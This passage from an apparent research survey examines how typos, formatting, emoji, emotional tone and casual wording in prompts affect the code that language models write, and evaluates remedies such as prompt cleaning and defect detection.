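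Paleyes and colleagues conclude that models cope much better with synonyms and paraphrases than with typos. This is partly because the typo rate counts characters, while the synonym rate counts words. If typos fall at random on 10% of characters, they affect about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), while a 10% synonym rate changes 10% of words. Synonyms also leave a readable word in place, even if it is the wrong one.

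The kind of task made a large difference:

- On 20 well-known LeetCode problems, the programs changed least, probably because the models had seen the problems in training and could recognize them from a few intact words.
- On 20 LeetCode problems from March 2025, too recent to be in the training data, similarity fell below 0.5 only after half of the prompt was different.
- On 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, it fell below 0.5 after only 10%. But even two programs from the same clean prompt had a similarity of only about 0.7, so there was less distance to fall.

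Paleyes and colleagues didn't run the programs, so a typo in an open-ended request may have led the model to another good solution. Still, HumanEval has been public since 2021, and if models recognize its problems despite the typos, tests on it could underestimate the harm that typos do to new requests. Akli and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results. Garbled function names, by contrast, exaggerate the harm.

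### Whether stronger models are more robust

In Yang and colleagues' HumanEval results, typos generally reduced stronger models' scores by a smaller percentage of their score without typos. The two DeepSeek models lost 17% and 23%, the four Qwen models between 11% and 13%, and the closed models between 3% and 10%.

There are clear exceptions. Typos caused GPT-4o, the oldest of the closed models, to lose ten problems and GPT-5 to lose 16, which cut GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o from ten problems to four. On LeetCode-Bench, the two models with the highest clean scores lost the most points. As in the ReCode results of Wang and colleagues, the stronger models may have lost more simply because they had more correct answers to lose.

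Akli and colleagues conclude that a model's size doesn't determine its robustness. Typos and formatting errors caused losses too small to show a trend either way. CodeLlama-7B and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, both lost nothing on HumanEval. The results for missing constraints do suggest a trend on HumanEval, if the losses are relative to the clean scores. The larger model lost a smaller share in all three families with a small and a large model. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 21%, for example, while the 33B version lost 14%. The two closed models each lost 10%. But on MBPP, the larger model lost a greater share in two of the three families.

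The newest coding models with published typo results are GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. For models released in 2026, the typo results come from tasks other than coding. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Korean exam questions. Wrong or missing letters within a syllable lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, both for this model and for Qwen3-235B.

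*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o on four general reasoning benchmarks. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy by an average of 8.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.3 points for GPT-5.4 in its standard mode, so the newer model was no more robust. In thinking mode, where GPT-5.4 writes out a longer chain of reasoning before answering, the average loss rose to 14.7 points.

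According to the paper, long reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. Accuracy scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but the result resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that typos made small coding models less stable when the models wrote pseudocode first. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, which might help explain why it lost more problems than GPT-4o on HumanEval, but garbled function names could also have caused that difference.

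## Layout, punctuation and markup

Layout noise changes the arrangement of a request but not its words. It includes changes to spaces, blank lines, capital letters, the colon or dash after a label, and the choice between plain text and a markup language such as Markdown. Small slips of this kind, such as stray capitals and spaces, did little harm in the NLPerturbator tests. The best-known result on layout is a gap of 76 points between two formats of the same task, but it comes from text classification with a model from 2023. The largest gap in a coding test was 54 points, mostly because one model stopped before writing any code.

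### Spread over equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced the measure that later studies build on. They test a model on the same task in several equivalent formats and report the difference between the best and worst scores:

spread = max m(pᵢ) − min m(pᵢ)

Here m(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format pᵢ. Each format is assembled from parts, starting with fields such as "Passage: \<text\>", and the value for each part is drawn at random from a list of commonly used values.

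| Part of the format | Some of the values |
|---|---|
| Capitals in a label | Passage, PASSAGE, passage |
| Between a label and its text | a colon, a dash, a line break |
| Between two fields | a space, two vertical bars, a line break |
| Numbering of answer options | 1, A, a, I |
| Marks around the number | (A), A., [A] |

Extra rules keep the formats natural and the meaning fixed. For example, only the labels change case, and if the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. A coding prompt with the labels "Task" and "Example" could vary in the same way, but Sclar and colleagues didn't test coding prompts. Their main results cover 34 classification and 19 multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples before each question.

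With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, and on a few tasks the spread exceeded 70 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats. A format that suits one model may not suit another. The better of two formats for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was also better for the 13-billion version only 57% of the time.

Which format is better can also depend on the scoring method. In one task, Sclar and colleagues first counted how often the model gave the right option a higher probability than the other options. By that measure, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. When they scored the text that the model wrote, removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61% to 33%.

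More recent work repeats the warning but adds no evidence about code. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the instability persists in larger models. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) reports that training on instructions raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) tested 24 formats on seven prompts and found that no format was best for all seven.

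### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

Markdown marks headings and lists with symbols such as `#` and `-`. YAML and JSON store data under named labels, YAML with indentation and JSON with brackets and quotation marks. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models from 2023 with the same instructions in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, in percent.

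| Model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.2 | 54.3 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 37.2 | 48.2 | 37.2 | 57.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4-32k | 76.2 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 22.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 82.9 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 3.7 |

JSON was the best format for both GPT-3.5 models and by far the worst for GPT-4-32k. He and colleagues read GPT-4-32k's answers to the JSON prompts and found that the model usually reasoned in plain text without writing the function. The pass rate counts a missing program the same as a wrong one, so experimenters should count outputs without code separately. Excluding JSON, GPT-4-32k's spread is 7.9 points.

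They also tested translation from Java to C#, C# to Java, and Java to Python. Plain text gave the lowest score for every model on all three tasks. The largest spread for the GPT-3.5 models was 11.9 points, on Java to C# (66.5 to 78.4), where the three structured formats scored within half a point of each other. The abstract reports a difference of up to 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo on code translation, but the 11.9-point spread is only 18% of the lower score.

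He and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but the translation results don't consistently support this. The largest spread, 14.9 points when translating C# to Java, belongs to one of the GPT-4 models, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which one. The translation scores are also weak evidence about correctness, because they use BLEU, which measures how much of a text's wording matches a reference. If plain text led the models to add an explanation or choose different variable names, BLEU would fall even if the program worked.

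A newer test on HumanEval found much smaller differences. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) converted the problems to JSON, Markdown and YAML without correcting their spelling, and ran GPT-4o ten times on each prompt. The average pass rates were 88.6% for the original prompts, 90.1% for JSON, 89.0% for Markdown and 87.3% for YAML. JSON raised the number of problems that GPT-4o solved in all ten runs from 123 to 131, but also raised the number it never solved from six to eight.

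Thureck and colleagues also had a small Mistral model rewrite the descriptions to make them clearer, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 74.8%. Rewriting changes words as well as layout, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of formatting, but it shows that trying to tidy up a prompt can do more harm than an inconsistent layout. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and models from 2026 may respond differently.

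### Why the best and worst formats differ by chance

GPT-4o's spread over the four layouts was 90.1 − 87.3 = 2.8 points, equivalent to fewer than five of the 164 problems. Even four copies of one prompt would have some spread, because GPT-4o solves certain problems only on some runs. If problem i passes with probability pᵢ, and each prompt gets r independent runs, the standard deviation of the average score over N problems is

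σ = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / r) / N

The pass rates that Thureck and colleagues report imply a σ of about 1.4 points with one run per prompt and 0.45 points with ten. If such scores are normally distributed, the average gap between the highest and lowest of several is a known multiple of σ. The last two columns give this gap in points.

| Identical formats | Multiple of σ | One run per prompt | Ten runs per prompt |
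|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

With one run per prompt, four identical formats would have an expected spread of 2.9 points, about the same as the spread between the four real formats. With ten runs, the expected spread falls to 0.9 points, so rerun noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The format may still have mattered on only a handful of problems, and another benchmark could rank the four formats differently.

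The same reasoning applies to the older results. On HumanEval, σ for a single run can't exceed 3.9 points, even if the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, so the expected spread across four identical formats is at most 8 points. The GPT-3.5 models' spreads of about 20 points are well above that limit, but GPT-4-1106-preview's spread of 3.7 points is below it. He and colleagues report p = 0.055 for that difference, but this p-value is too small because they chose the best and worst formats after seeing the scores and then tested them as though they had picked the pair in advance.

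Sclar and colleagues tested each format on about 1,000 questions. If the formats changed individual answers at random, without any format being better overall, the expected spread across ten formats could be up to about five points. That could account for much of the median spread of 7.5 points, but not for spreads above 70.

Spread also grows as an experimenter tries more formats. Going from 10 to 20 formats widened the spread by at least five points on about 17% of Sclar and colleagues' tasks, partly because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually bad format. Two studies' spreads are therefore comparable only if they used similar numbers of formats and runs. An experimenter can estimate the spread more fairly by picking the best and worst formats on one set of runs, then measuring the difference between them on fresh runs, preferably with new problems.

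### A space at the end of a prompt

A stray space at the end of a prompt can seriously harm the model's output. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "I like" becomes "I" and " like". *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) describes how, when a prompt ends with "I" and a space, the space becomes its own token and the model has to continue with "like" without its usual space, a sequence that almost never appeared in training. A Python prompt that stops partway through an indentation causes the same problem, because the tokenizer normally joins all the spaces into one token.

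Code prompts that end just after a punctuation mark are especially likely to split a token. Many tokenizers treat `):` as a single token, so a prompt that ends with `)` splits it if the next character should be `:`. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, showed models a short program and asked them to repeat it, with the first part of the copy already filled in. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 88% of the time when the copy ended at a token boundary, but 5% when it ended inside the next token, just after a punctuation mark. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 99% to 5%. Common errors were an extra space or a skipped character.

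Xu and colleagues chose these endings to expose the problem, so the figures don't estimate how often a typical completion fails. Larger models did as badly as smaller ones or worse, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly which characters the tokenizer merges. If `)` and `:` almost always appear as one token, a lone `)` is strong evidence that no colon follows.

Chat assistants generally avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. It mainly affects editors that complete code as the programmer types, and experiments that give a plain completion model the start of a function. For these experiments, the simplest precaution is to leave no space at the end of the prompt. The evaluation program in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) moves any trailing space to the start of the expected answer.

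Users can pause anywhere while typing in an editor, so a prompt may end partway through a token. Token healing, a common remedy, removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model begin with text that matches the removed characters. This raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the code task from 5% to 94%. But removing one token isn't always enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives a prompt that still leads to the misspelling "worlwide" after token healing. ByteSampler, which considers every token sequence consistent with the typed text, reached 100% in Xu and colleagues' test and needed about one extra pass through the model per completion.

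### Layout in pasted code

People often paste code into a request, and in Java, C# and C++, its line breaks and indentation mostly help human readers. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, removed these and unnecessary spaces from programs, then had ten models fill in a missing middle section. The average effect on pass@1 was small. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 79.1% with normal layout and 80.0% without it. When only one kind of layout was removed at a time, Gemini 1.5 did worse, with a significant drop in its scores, while Claude 3.7's scores changed by less than 1.6%.

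Adding spaces had a similarly small average effect, but it changed individual results. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) inserted optional spaces into Java and Python code, for example changing `.factorial` to `. factorial`, and asked nine open models to repair, explain or translate it. The most harmful rule, which put a space after every operator in the Java programs, lowered average accuracy from 49.7% to 46.8%. Llama-3 8B lost 8.3 points, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 0.1. Even so, Qwen's results flipped between right and wrong in 6.1% of the cases where an edit changed the input. That figure is an average over all the rules in the study, some of which rename variables instead of adding spaces.

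In Python, indentation is part of the program:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result += price
    return result
```

Given [2, 3], this function returns 5. If the last line moves four spaces to the right, it falls inside the loop and the function returns 2. If a chat window strips all the indentation, a reader can't be sure which version the user meant. If a model then picks the wrong one, the experimenter shouldn't count its answer as a failure to cope with noise, because the request was incomplete. For this reason, Pan and colleagues removed only unnecessary spaces from Python code.

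Brackets and capitals can matter just as much. `[[1, 2], [3]]` is a list of two lists, while `[1, 2, 3]` is a list of three numbers. `Total` and `total` are different names. Markdown can also damage code that isn't marked as code. The double underscores in `__init__` turn the word bold, so text copied from the displayed page contains only "init".

An experimenter can check whether a layout change is harmless by parsing the pasted code before and after the edit and comparing the syntax trees, as Pan and colleagues did. The trees will differ if a `return` moves into a loop, but not if someone adds a blank line. This comparison works only for complete, valid code. Expected output, error messages and data files need the same character-by-character check as other protected parts of a prompt, because the program may have to reproduce their exact spacing.

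## Emoji, emotional tone and chat-style wording

Emoji, slang, greetings and expressions of frustration don't look like code, so a model is probably less likely to mistake them for part of a command than it is to mistake an emoticon for one. They could still end up in the output or change the style of the answer. Researchers have measured how emotional wording affects short Python tasks and how a casual style affects bug fixes in large projects. There appears to be no published controlled test of emoji in coding prompts.

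### Where an emoji can end up

Unix shell operators are all ordinary keyboard characters, so the shell treats an emoji like a letter. In `rm *.tmp 🙏`, the emoji is read as the name of another file to delete. The command deletes the temporary files and then reports that it can't find a file called 🙏. The error does no damage, but a script that continues only after a successful command will stop. In Python, an emoji outside a string or comment is a syntax error, which is hard to miss.

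An emoji in a comment doesn't affect what the program does, but an emoji in a string or file name can. For example, a function that returns "Done 🎉" fails a test that expects "Done". If a user asks for a script that saves a report and ends the request with 🎉, the model might put the emoji in the file name, and a program that looks for `report.txt` won't find it.

A few emoji contain shell characters. The boxed asterisk on a phone keyboard is an ordinary `*` followed by two special characters that draw the box. If a program cleans up a command by deleting all non-ASCII characters, `rm` followed by this emoji becomes `rm *`, which would delete nearly every file in the directory.

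An emoji can also replace a word. *TokSuite* (2025), a set of tests for comparing tokenizers, includes the prompt "The capital of Japan is" with the Japanese flag emoji in place of "Japan". A model that ignores the flag can't answer, so a test like this measures whether the model understands emoji rather than whether decorative emoji distract it.

### Evidence from outside coding

The closest controlled test of decorative emoji uses trivia questions. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) made 15 kinds of change to questions such as "What is the capital of France?", including adding random emoji and slang such as "lol" and "rofl". They tested whether storing a model's parameters in fewer bits makes it more sensitive to such changes, and found that Llama 3 8B handled them about as well in 4-bit versions as at full precision.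 An emoji has few places to appear in a short factual answer, so even a very robust result on trivia wouldn't show how emoji in a prompt affect generated code. Ayadi and colleagues cite evidence that emoji are now more common than emoticons in digital communication, though Jiang and colleagues surveyed developers about emoticons.

Older small models sometimes can't read emoji. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The tokenizer of one model, ELECTRA, replaced at least one piece of text with an "unknown" placeholder in 93.6% of the examples with emoji. Emoji pushed the model's errors towards "neither", while filler words pushed them towards "contradicts". A test that mixes emoji with slang could therefore hide two different effects. Most current tokenizers work on bytes and don't lose emoji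 in this way.

Emoji can change the behaviour of larger models too. Cui, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, found that harmful prompts containing emoji led seven models to produce toxic text. In the paper's 2025 version, the models produced less of this text when the researchers removed the emoji or translated them back into words. The study didn't measure code, and its emoji helped to express the harmful request, so its results don't show how a thumbs-up in a coding prompt would affect the code.

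Its comparison is still a good model for a coding test. The simplest version would take a benchmark with unit tests, such as HumanEval, and give each problem four endings:

| Version | End of the request |
|---|---|
| Clean | …the largest even number in a list. |
| Emoji | …the largest even number in a list. 🙏 |
| Words | …the largest even number in a list. Thank you. |
| Symbol | …the largest even number in a list. ◆ |

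Running each version about ten times would show whether the emoji does more harm than another unusual character (the diamond) or another extra ending ("Thank you."). It would also be worth counting how often the emoji appears in the code's comments, strings and names.

### Emotional rewrites of coding tasks

*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how a prompt's tone affects code. A DeepSeek model rewrote the HumanEval problem descriptions as if programmers in different moods had written them. The rewrites combined eight moods (focused, excited, confident, tired, calm, anxious, frustrated and stressed) with personality traits such as experience and attitude to risk. Each of the 164 problems got 30 rewrites at each of three strengths, 14,760 in all. Fourteen open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families wrote 16 programs per prompt.

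The pass rate changed by an average of 7.8 points with light rewrites, 8.2 with moderate ones and 7.8 with heavy ones. These averages count gains and losses alike, so they don't show that emotional wording makes code worse. Random variation between runs also adds to them. If a model passes a problem on half of its runs, a pass rate based on 16 runs will be off by about ten points on average, even if tone has no effect. Problems that the model always or never solves don't have this error, so chance may explain only part of the roughly eight-point change.

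Heavy rewrites changed the results no more than light ones. This is easier to explain if any rewording moves the pass rate by a similar amount than if the emotion is the cause. Ma and colleagues didn't include rewrites in a neutral tone, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The paper also reports average changes by model family of 24.2 points for Qwen, 20.7 for DeepSeek and 19.7 for Llama, which can't come from the same calculation as an overall average of eight. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the order of the steps may account for it. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time with the original wording, always with half of the rewrites and never with the others. Averaging the results for all the rewrites and then comparing that average with the original gives a change of zero, while measuring the size of the change for each rewrite and then averaging gives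 50 points.

Ma and colleagues summarize each model's stability in a score that they call AUC-E. For each strength d, they compute the elasticity E(d), which is 1 minus the average absolute change in the model's score. In the main version, the score gives more weight to programs that the model considered more probable. They then combine the three strengths:

AUC-E = (E(0.1) + 4 × E(0.2) + E(0.3)) / 9

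The stability score is described as ranging from 0 to 1, but its weights add up to only 6/9, so a perfectly stable model would score 0.667. The most stable model, Qwen-1.5B, scored 0.646, which is 97% of that maximum. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest pass rate (82.0%) but scored about 0.40, or 60% of the maximum.

Ma and colleagues conclude that stability and performance are separate qualities, because the correlation between them wasn't significant (−0.43, p = 0.12). But with only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval is −0.88 to 0.25, so a strong tendency for better models to be less stable is still possible. Such a tendency might also mean little, since the weakest model solved only 3% of the problems and its score could hardly fall.

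Emotional rewrites can also change the task. The paper opens with a frustrated developer who needs "to find the longest increasing subsequence, any ideas?" and a formal request for a function that computes the subsequence's length. Given [3, 1, 2], the function in the formal request should return 2, while a reasonable answer to the developer would be [1, 2] or some advice. Some of the personality templates specify words such as "optimal", which could add a requirement for speed.

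*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote 1,000 data science questions from the coding benchmark DS-1000, along with two reading tests, in the styles of many invented personas. The performance change for a single model varied by 15–80% between groups of these personas. Like the gap between the best and worst prompt formats, this range overstates what a typical user would see. Two language models checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and their verdicts overlapped by about 85%, so some prompts may be faulty.

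*Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2024) differs from these studies in giving a personality to the model, as an instruction about what kind of programmer to be. Pass rates rose in 23 of 28 combinations of model and benchmark, but this doesn't show how a model reacts to the user's mood.

### Polite and rude prompts

Most research on politeness in prompts has used questions with short answers, and there seems to be no equivalent test on code. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference equal to two of the 50 questions. The result attracted attention because earlier work had linked rudeness to worse answers.

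A larger test casts doubt on that difference. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. It averaged 88.5% with very polite prompts and 88.6% with sycophantic ones, while the ten very polite runs alone ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found mostly insignificant effects for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and no significant ones for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Emotional additions also had little effect. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), the change in average score ranged from −0.1% for angry additions to +2.2% for encouraging ones.

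Politeness can also weaken an instruction. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) used eight wordings, from "Could you please" to an insult and a threat. A restriction begins "You don't need to" at the polite end, "Don't" in the middle and "Never" near the rude end. In a coding request, "you don't need to use external libraries" allows the model to use them, while "never use external libraries" forbids it. If those libraries aren't installed where the tests run, the polite prompt will score worse because it describes a different task. A fair test would change only the words around the restriction. Phrasing a request as a question can have its own effect, as the NLPerturbator study found with older code models.

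### Formal bug reports as chat messages

Benchmarks for coding agents, which work on whole projects, usually describe each task with a report from GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss problems. These reports tend to be formal and detailed. Earlier benchmarks turned them into short chat messages, but this changes the style and removes information at the same time. *RealSWE* separates the change in style from the loss of information.

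Work on a new benchmark began with 718 requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. About 87% of the requests were casual, compared with 6% of the reports in two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Developers described the correct behavior in only 5% of the real bug-fix requests, compared with 74% of the benchmark reports. One request in the new benchmark, about the plotting library Matplotlib, reads "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0" and doesn't specify the limits the user wants.

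The team sorted the information in 381 benchmark reports by kind, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the reports casually, and then removed one kind of information at a time. Each model worked on every version three times. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, for two DeepSeek V4 and two MiMo V2.5 models. Each row starts from the version in the row above.

| Change to the request | Bug fixes (192) | Feature requests (189) |
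|---|---|---|
| Casual style, all information kept | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Supporting details removed | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Desired behaviour (bugs) or motivation (features) removed | −8.0 | −3.4 |

For bug fixes, the supporting details were the steps to reproduce the bug, the software versions and miscellaneous notes. Requests that kept only the description of the fault scored nearly ten points below the originals, and removing the desired behaviour accounted for eight of those points. The loss was significant for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation significantly affected only DeepSeek V4 Flash.

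None of the eight comparisons of style was significant, but they don't rule out a modest effect. For example, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The study also tested style only in a narrow sense, by rewriting prompts as casual, confident commands that avoid the first person and preserve code, error messages and file paths exactly. It didn't test emoji, typos or the newest frontier models.

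A request that leaves out the desired behaviour is underspecified under the definition used for surface noise. Several repairs might fit what the user wrote, but the benchmark's tests may accept only one. Some of the eight-point loss could therefore come from reasonable programs that the tests reject.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) offers another way to study the missing information. It gives instructions for a model to hide chosen categories, such as error messages or version numbers, while keeping the report realistic. Because the model also rewrites the report, an experimenter would still need a rewritten version with nothing hidden for comparison.

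Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) found that developers accepted Copilot's code more often when the issue was self-contained, unambiguous and well scoped, and less often when it depended on outside configuration or other software. But those tasks may have been harder, and developers who write clear issues may also choose more suitable work for an agent.

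A short first message matters less if the user adds the missing details later. *RealSWE* gives the agent one message and no chance to ask questions. In *SWE-chat*, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and repeatedly corrects the agent's work. When these users leave out the desired behaviour, the result may be an extra round of correction instead of a failed task.

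## Reducing errors from noisy prompts

A team can try to prevent misreadings by cleaning a request, checking it for gaps, rewording it, or training the model to cope with noise. It can also limit what a misread command can destroy. The preventive measures that researchers have tested bring modest gains at best, so an agent that runs commands needs both protections.

### Cleaning the prompt

The simplest way to clean a prompt is to run a spelling corrector, which replaces each unknown word with the dictionary word that takes the fewest edits to reach. This uses very little compute, but the corrector misses typos that spell another word and can't distinguish deliberate odd spellings from mistakes.

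Web browsers, for example, send a site the address of the page a visitor came from in a header called `Referer`, a misspelling that became part of the standard. Suppose a user types "Wrtie a function that retruns the Referer header." A corrector fixes the two typos but may also change `Referer` to `Referrer`. The function then looks for a header that browsers don't send, so it finds nothing for any visitor and raises no error. Correcting the parameter name `delimeter` in HumanEval's `intersperse` function is less harmful, but it would break existing code that calls `intersperse(numbers=[1, 2], delimeter=4)`.

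A language model can use the rest of a sentence to work out what a word should be. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested self-denoising, in which a model repairs its own instruction before doing the task. The model gets a few examples of repaired sentences and a list of words to leave alone. In the iterative version, it repeats the repair until the text stops changing or it has been called five times.

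The tests used Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table shows how much of its accuracy a model lost compared with when it was given the undamaged instruction.

| Method | Typos | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| One cleaning call | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Up to five calls | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Up to five calls, after training on 2,900 repaired examples | 3.0% | 7.2% |
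| Swapping in more predictable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

One call removed about four fifths of the loss from typos, and further calls added almost nothing. Replaced words were harder to repair because they don't look misspelled. Choosing more predictable words made the results worse. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) describes an earlier variant that hides words and asks the model to fill the gaps. That would be risky in a coding request, where "ascending" and "descending" fit the same gap equally well.

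These results may not apply to code. The noise was also unusually harmful, because a search program kept the edits that lowered accuracy most. Each dataset used a single instruction, so the model had to clean it only once, whereas an assistant would need at least one extra call for every new request.

Yang and colleagues tested iterative self-denoising, in which a model repeatedly cleans its own prompt, on coding prompts to which they had added heavy keyboard typos. Across three models and three benchmarks, the change in pass@1 ranged from −1.9 to +4.3 points and averaged +1.1. Using a much larger Qwen model to clean the prompts instead raised pass@1 by an average of 0.8 points, but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's HumanEval score by 5.5 points.

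Cleaning the prompts sometimes lowered scores far more. When the cleaner worked from a few examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score fell from 80.0% to 19.2% on MBPP prompts with typos. When the larger Qwen model cleaned reworded MBPP prompts, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's score fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. Losses this large suggest that the cleaner removed information needed to write every program, such as the tests that show the function's name.

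Correcting lighter typos can raise scores only slightly. Akli and colleagues found that typos and formatting errors lowered HumanEval scores by an average of 1.1 points. A prompt-cleaning tool that undid all of that harm would still lower the score overall if it caused new failures on more than about one task in ninety.

A cleaner can avoid some of this damage by replacing code, names, paths and quoted text with placeholders, then restoring the originals afterwards. This is safer than telling a model to leave that text unchanged. Yang and colleagues also reject a cleaned prompt if its length has changed by more than half. This check catches a model that starts solving the task instead of correcting the prompt, and it rejected 74% of the prompts that DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B cleaned. But it can't catch a change of meaning that barely affects the length, such as replacing "largest" with "smallest".

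### Detecting a defective request

Cleaning a prompt can't restore a constraint the user never wrote, so Akli and colleagues built SpecValidator, a classifier that labels a request as clean, vague, missing a constraint, or containing a typo or formatting error. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, on 8,766 task descriptions, a quarter of them unaltered. The best version used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters (0.14% of the total here) and leaves the rest fixed.

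The table compares it with two general models, given either no labelled examples or four. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of defects found. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels.

| Classifier | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no examples | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| GPT-5-mini, four examples | 0.462 | 0.276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no examples | 0.518 | 0.359 |
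| Claude Sonnet 4, four examples | 0.557 | 0.412 |
| SpecValidator with LoRA | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| SpecValidator, all parameters trained | 0.788 | 0.722 |

The paper's abstract and introduction report different scores for the general models because the abstract gives their scores without examples and the introduction gives their scores with four examples. SpecValidator also had an advantage over the general models because it was trained on defects made in the same way as those in the test.

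The classifier's most common mistake was confusing clean requests with requests missing a constraint. This distinction matters most in use because missing constraints do far more harm than typos. It is also the hardest to learn because the classifier has to detect that something is absent.

Akli and colleagues then ran SpecValidator on 456 original benchmark descriptions, and it flagged 83 as defective. Three researchers checked the 33 from MBPP and agreed that 24 were incomplete. They didn't inspect the 50 from LiveCodeBench, but cite models' poor results on those problems as evidence of defects. By their count, an average of 7.7 of the ten models failed each flagged LiveCodeBench problem. But judging by the models' overall scores, 7.6 of them fail an average problem on that benchmark, so the flagged problems may be no harder than the rest. On MBPP the difference is larger, at 6.7 against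 5.4.

A 1.5-billion-parameter classifier is small enough to run locally on every request. But it identifies only the type of defect, so the user or another model still has to work out which constraint is missing. The detection scores also don't measure how many more programs would pass after users corrected their requests. It makes sense for a team to let prompts labeled as having typos through, and to ask the user a question when a prompt is labeled as missing a constraint.

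### Rewording the request or planning the program

Some tools change the wording even when the request contains no error. Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, used an evolutionary search to find prompt-rewriting rules that turn failures into passes. Each rule names a pattern, an edit and any exceptions. One rule rewrites "1 ≤ n ≤ 10^5" as "n is at least 1 and at most 100000". The search starts with six handwritten rules, uses GPT-5-mini to revise them based on which programs passed, and keeps rule sets that work on problems where the others fail.

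The full method, DualFix, starts after a program fails. GPT-4o-mini first rewrites the task description using the error message and one failing test. If the new program also fails, GPT-4o-mini applies the evolved rules to the original description instead. The comparison method, Self-Fix, shows the coding model its own program and the error and asks for a correction.

| Model and benchmark | Failed at first | Fixed by Self-Fix | Fixed by rules alone | Fixed by DualFix |
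|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 194 | 9 | 23 | 39 |
| Codestral-22B, LiveCodeBench | 190 | 15 | 41 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 72 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, APPS | 268 | 6 | 22 | 31 |
| Codestral-22B, APPS | 253 | 15 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, APPS | 108 | 22 | 30 | 33 |

For the two weaker models, DualFix fixed about three to five times as many problems as Self-Fix. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it fixed about one and a half times as many, using rules that the search had developed for Codestral. DualFix had two attempts, while Self-Fix had one.

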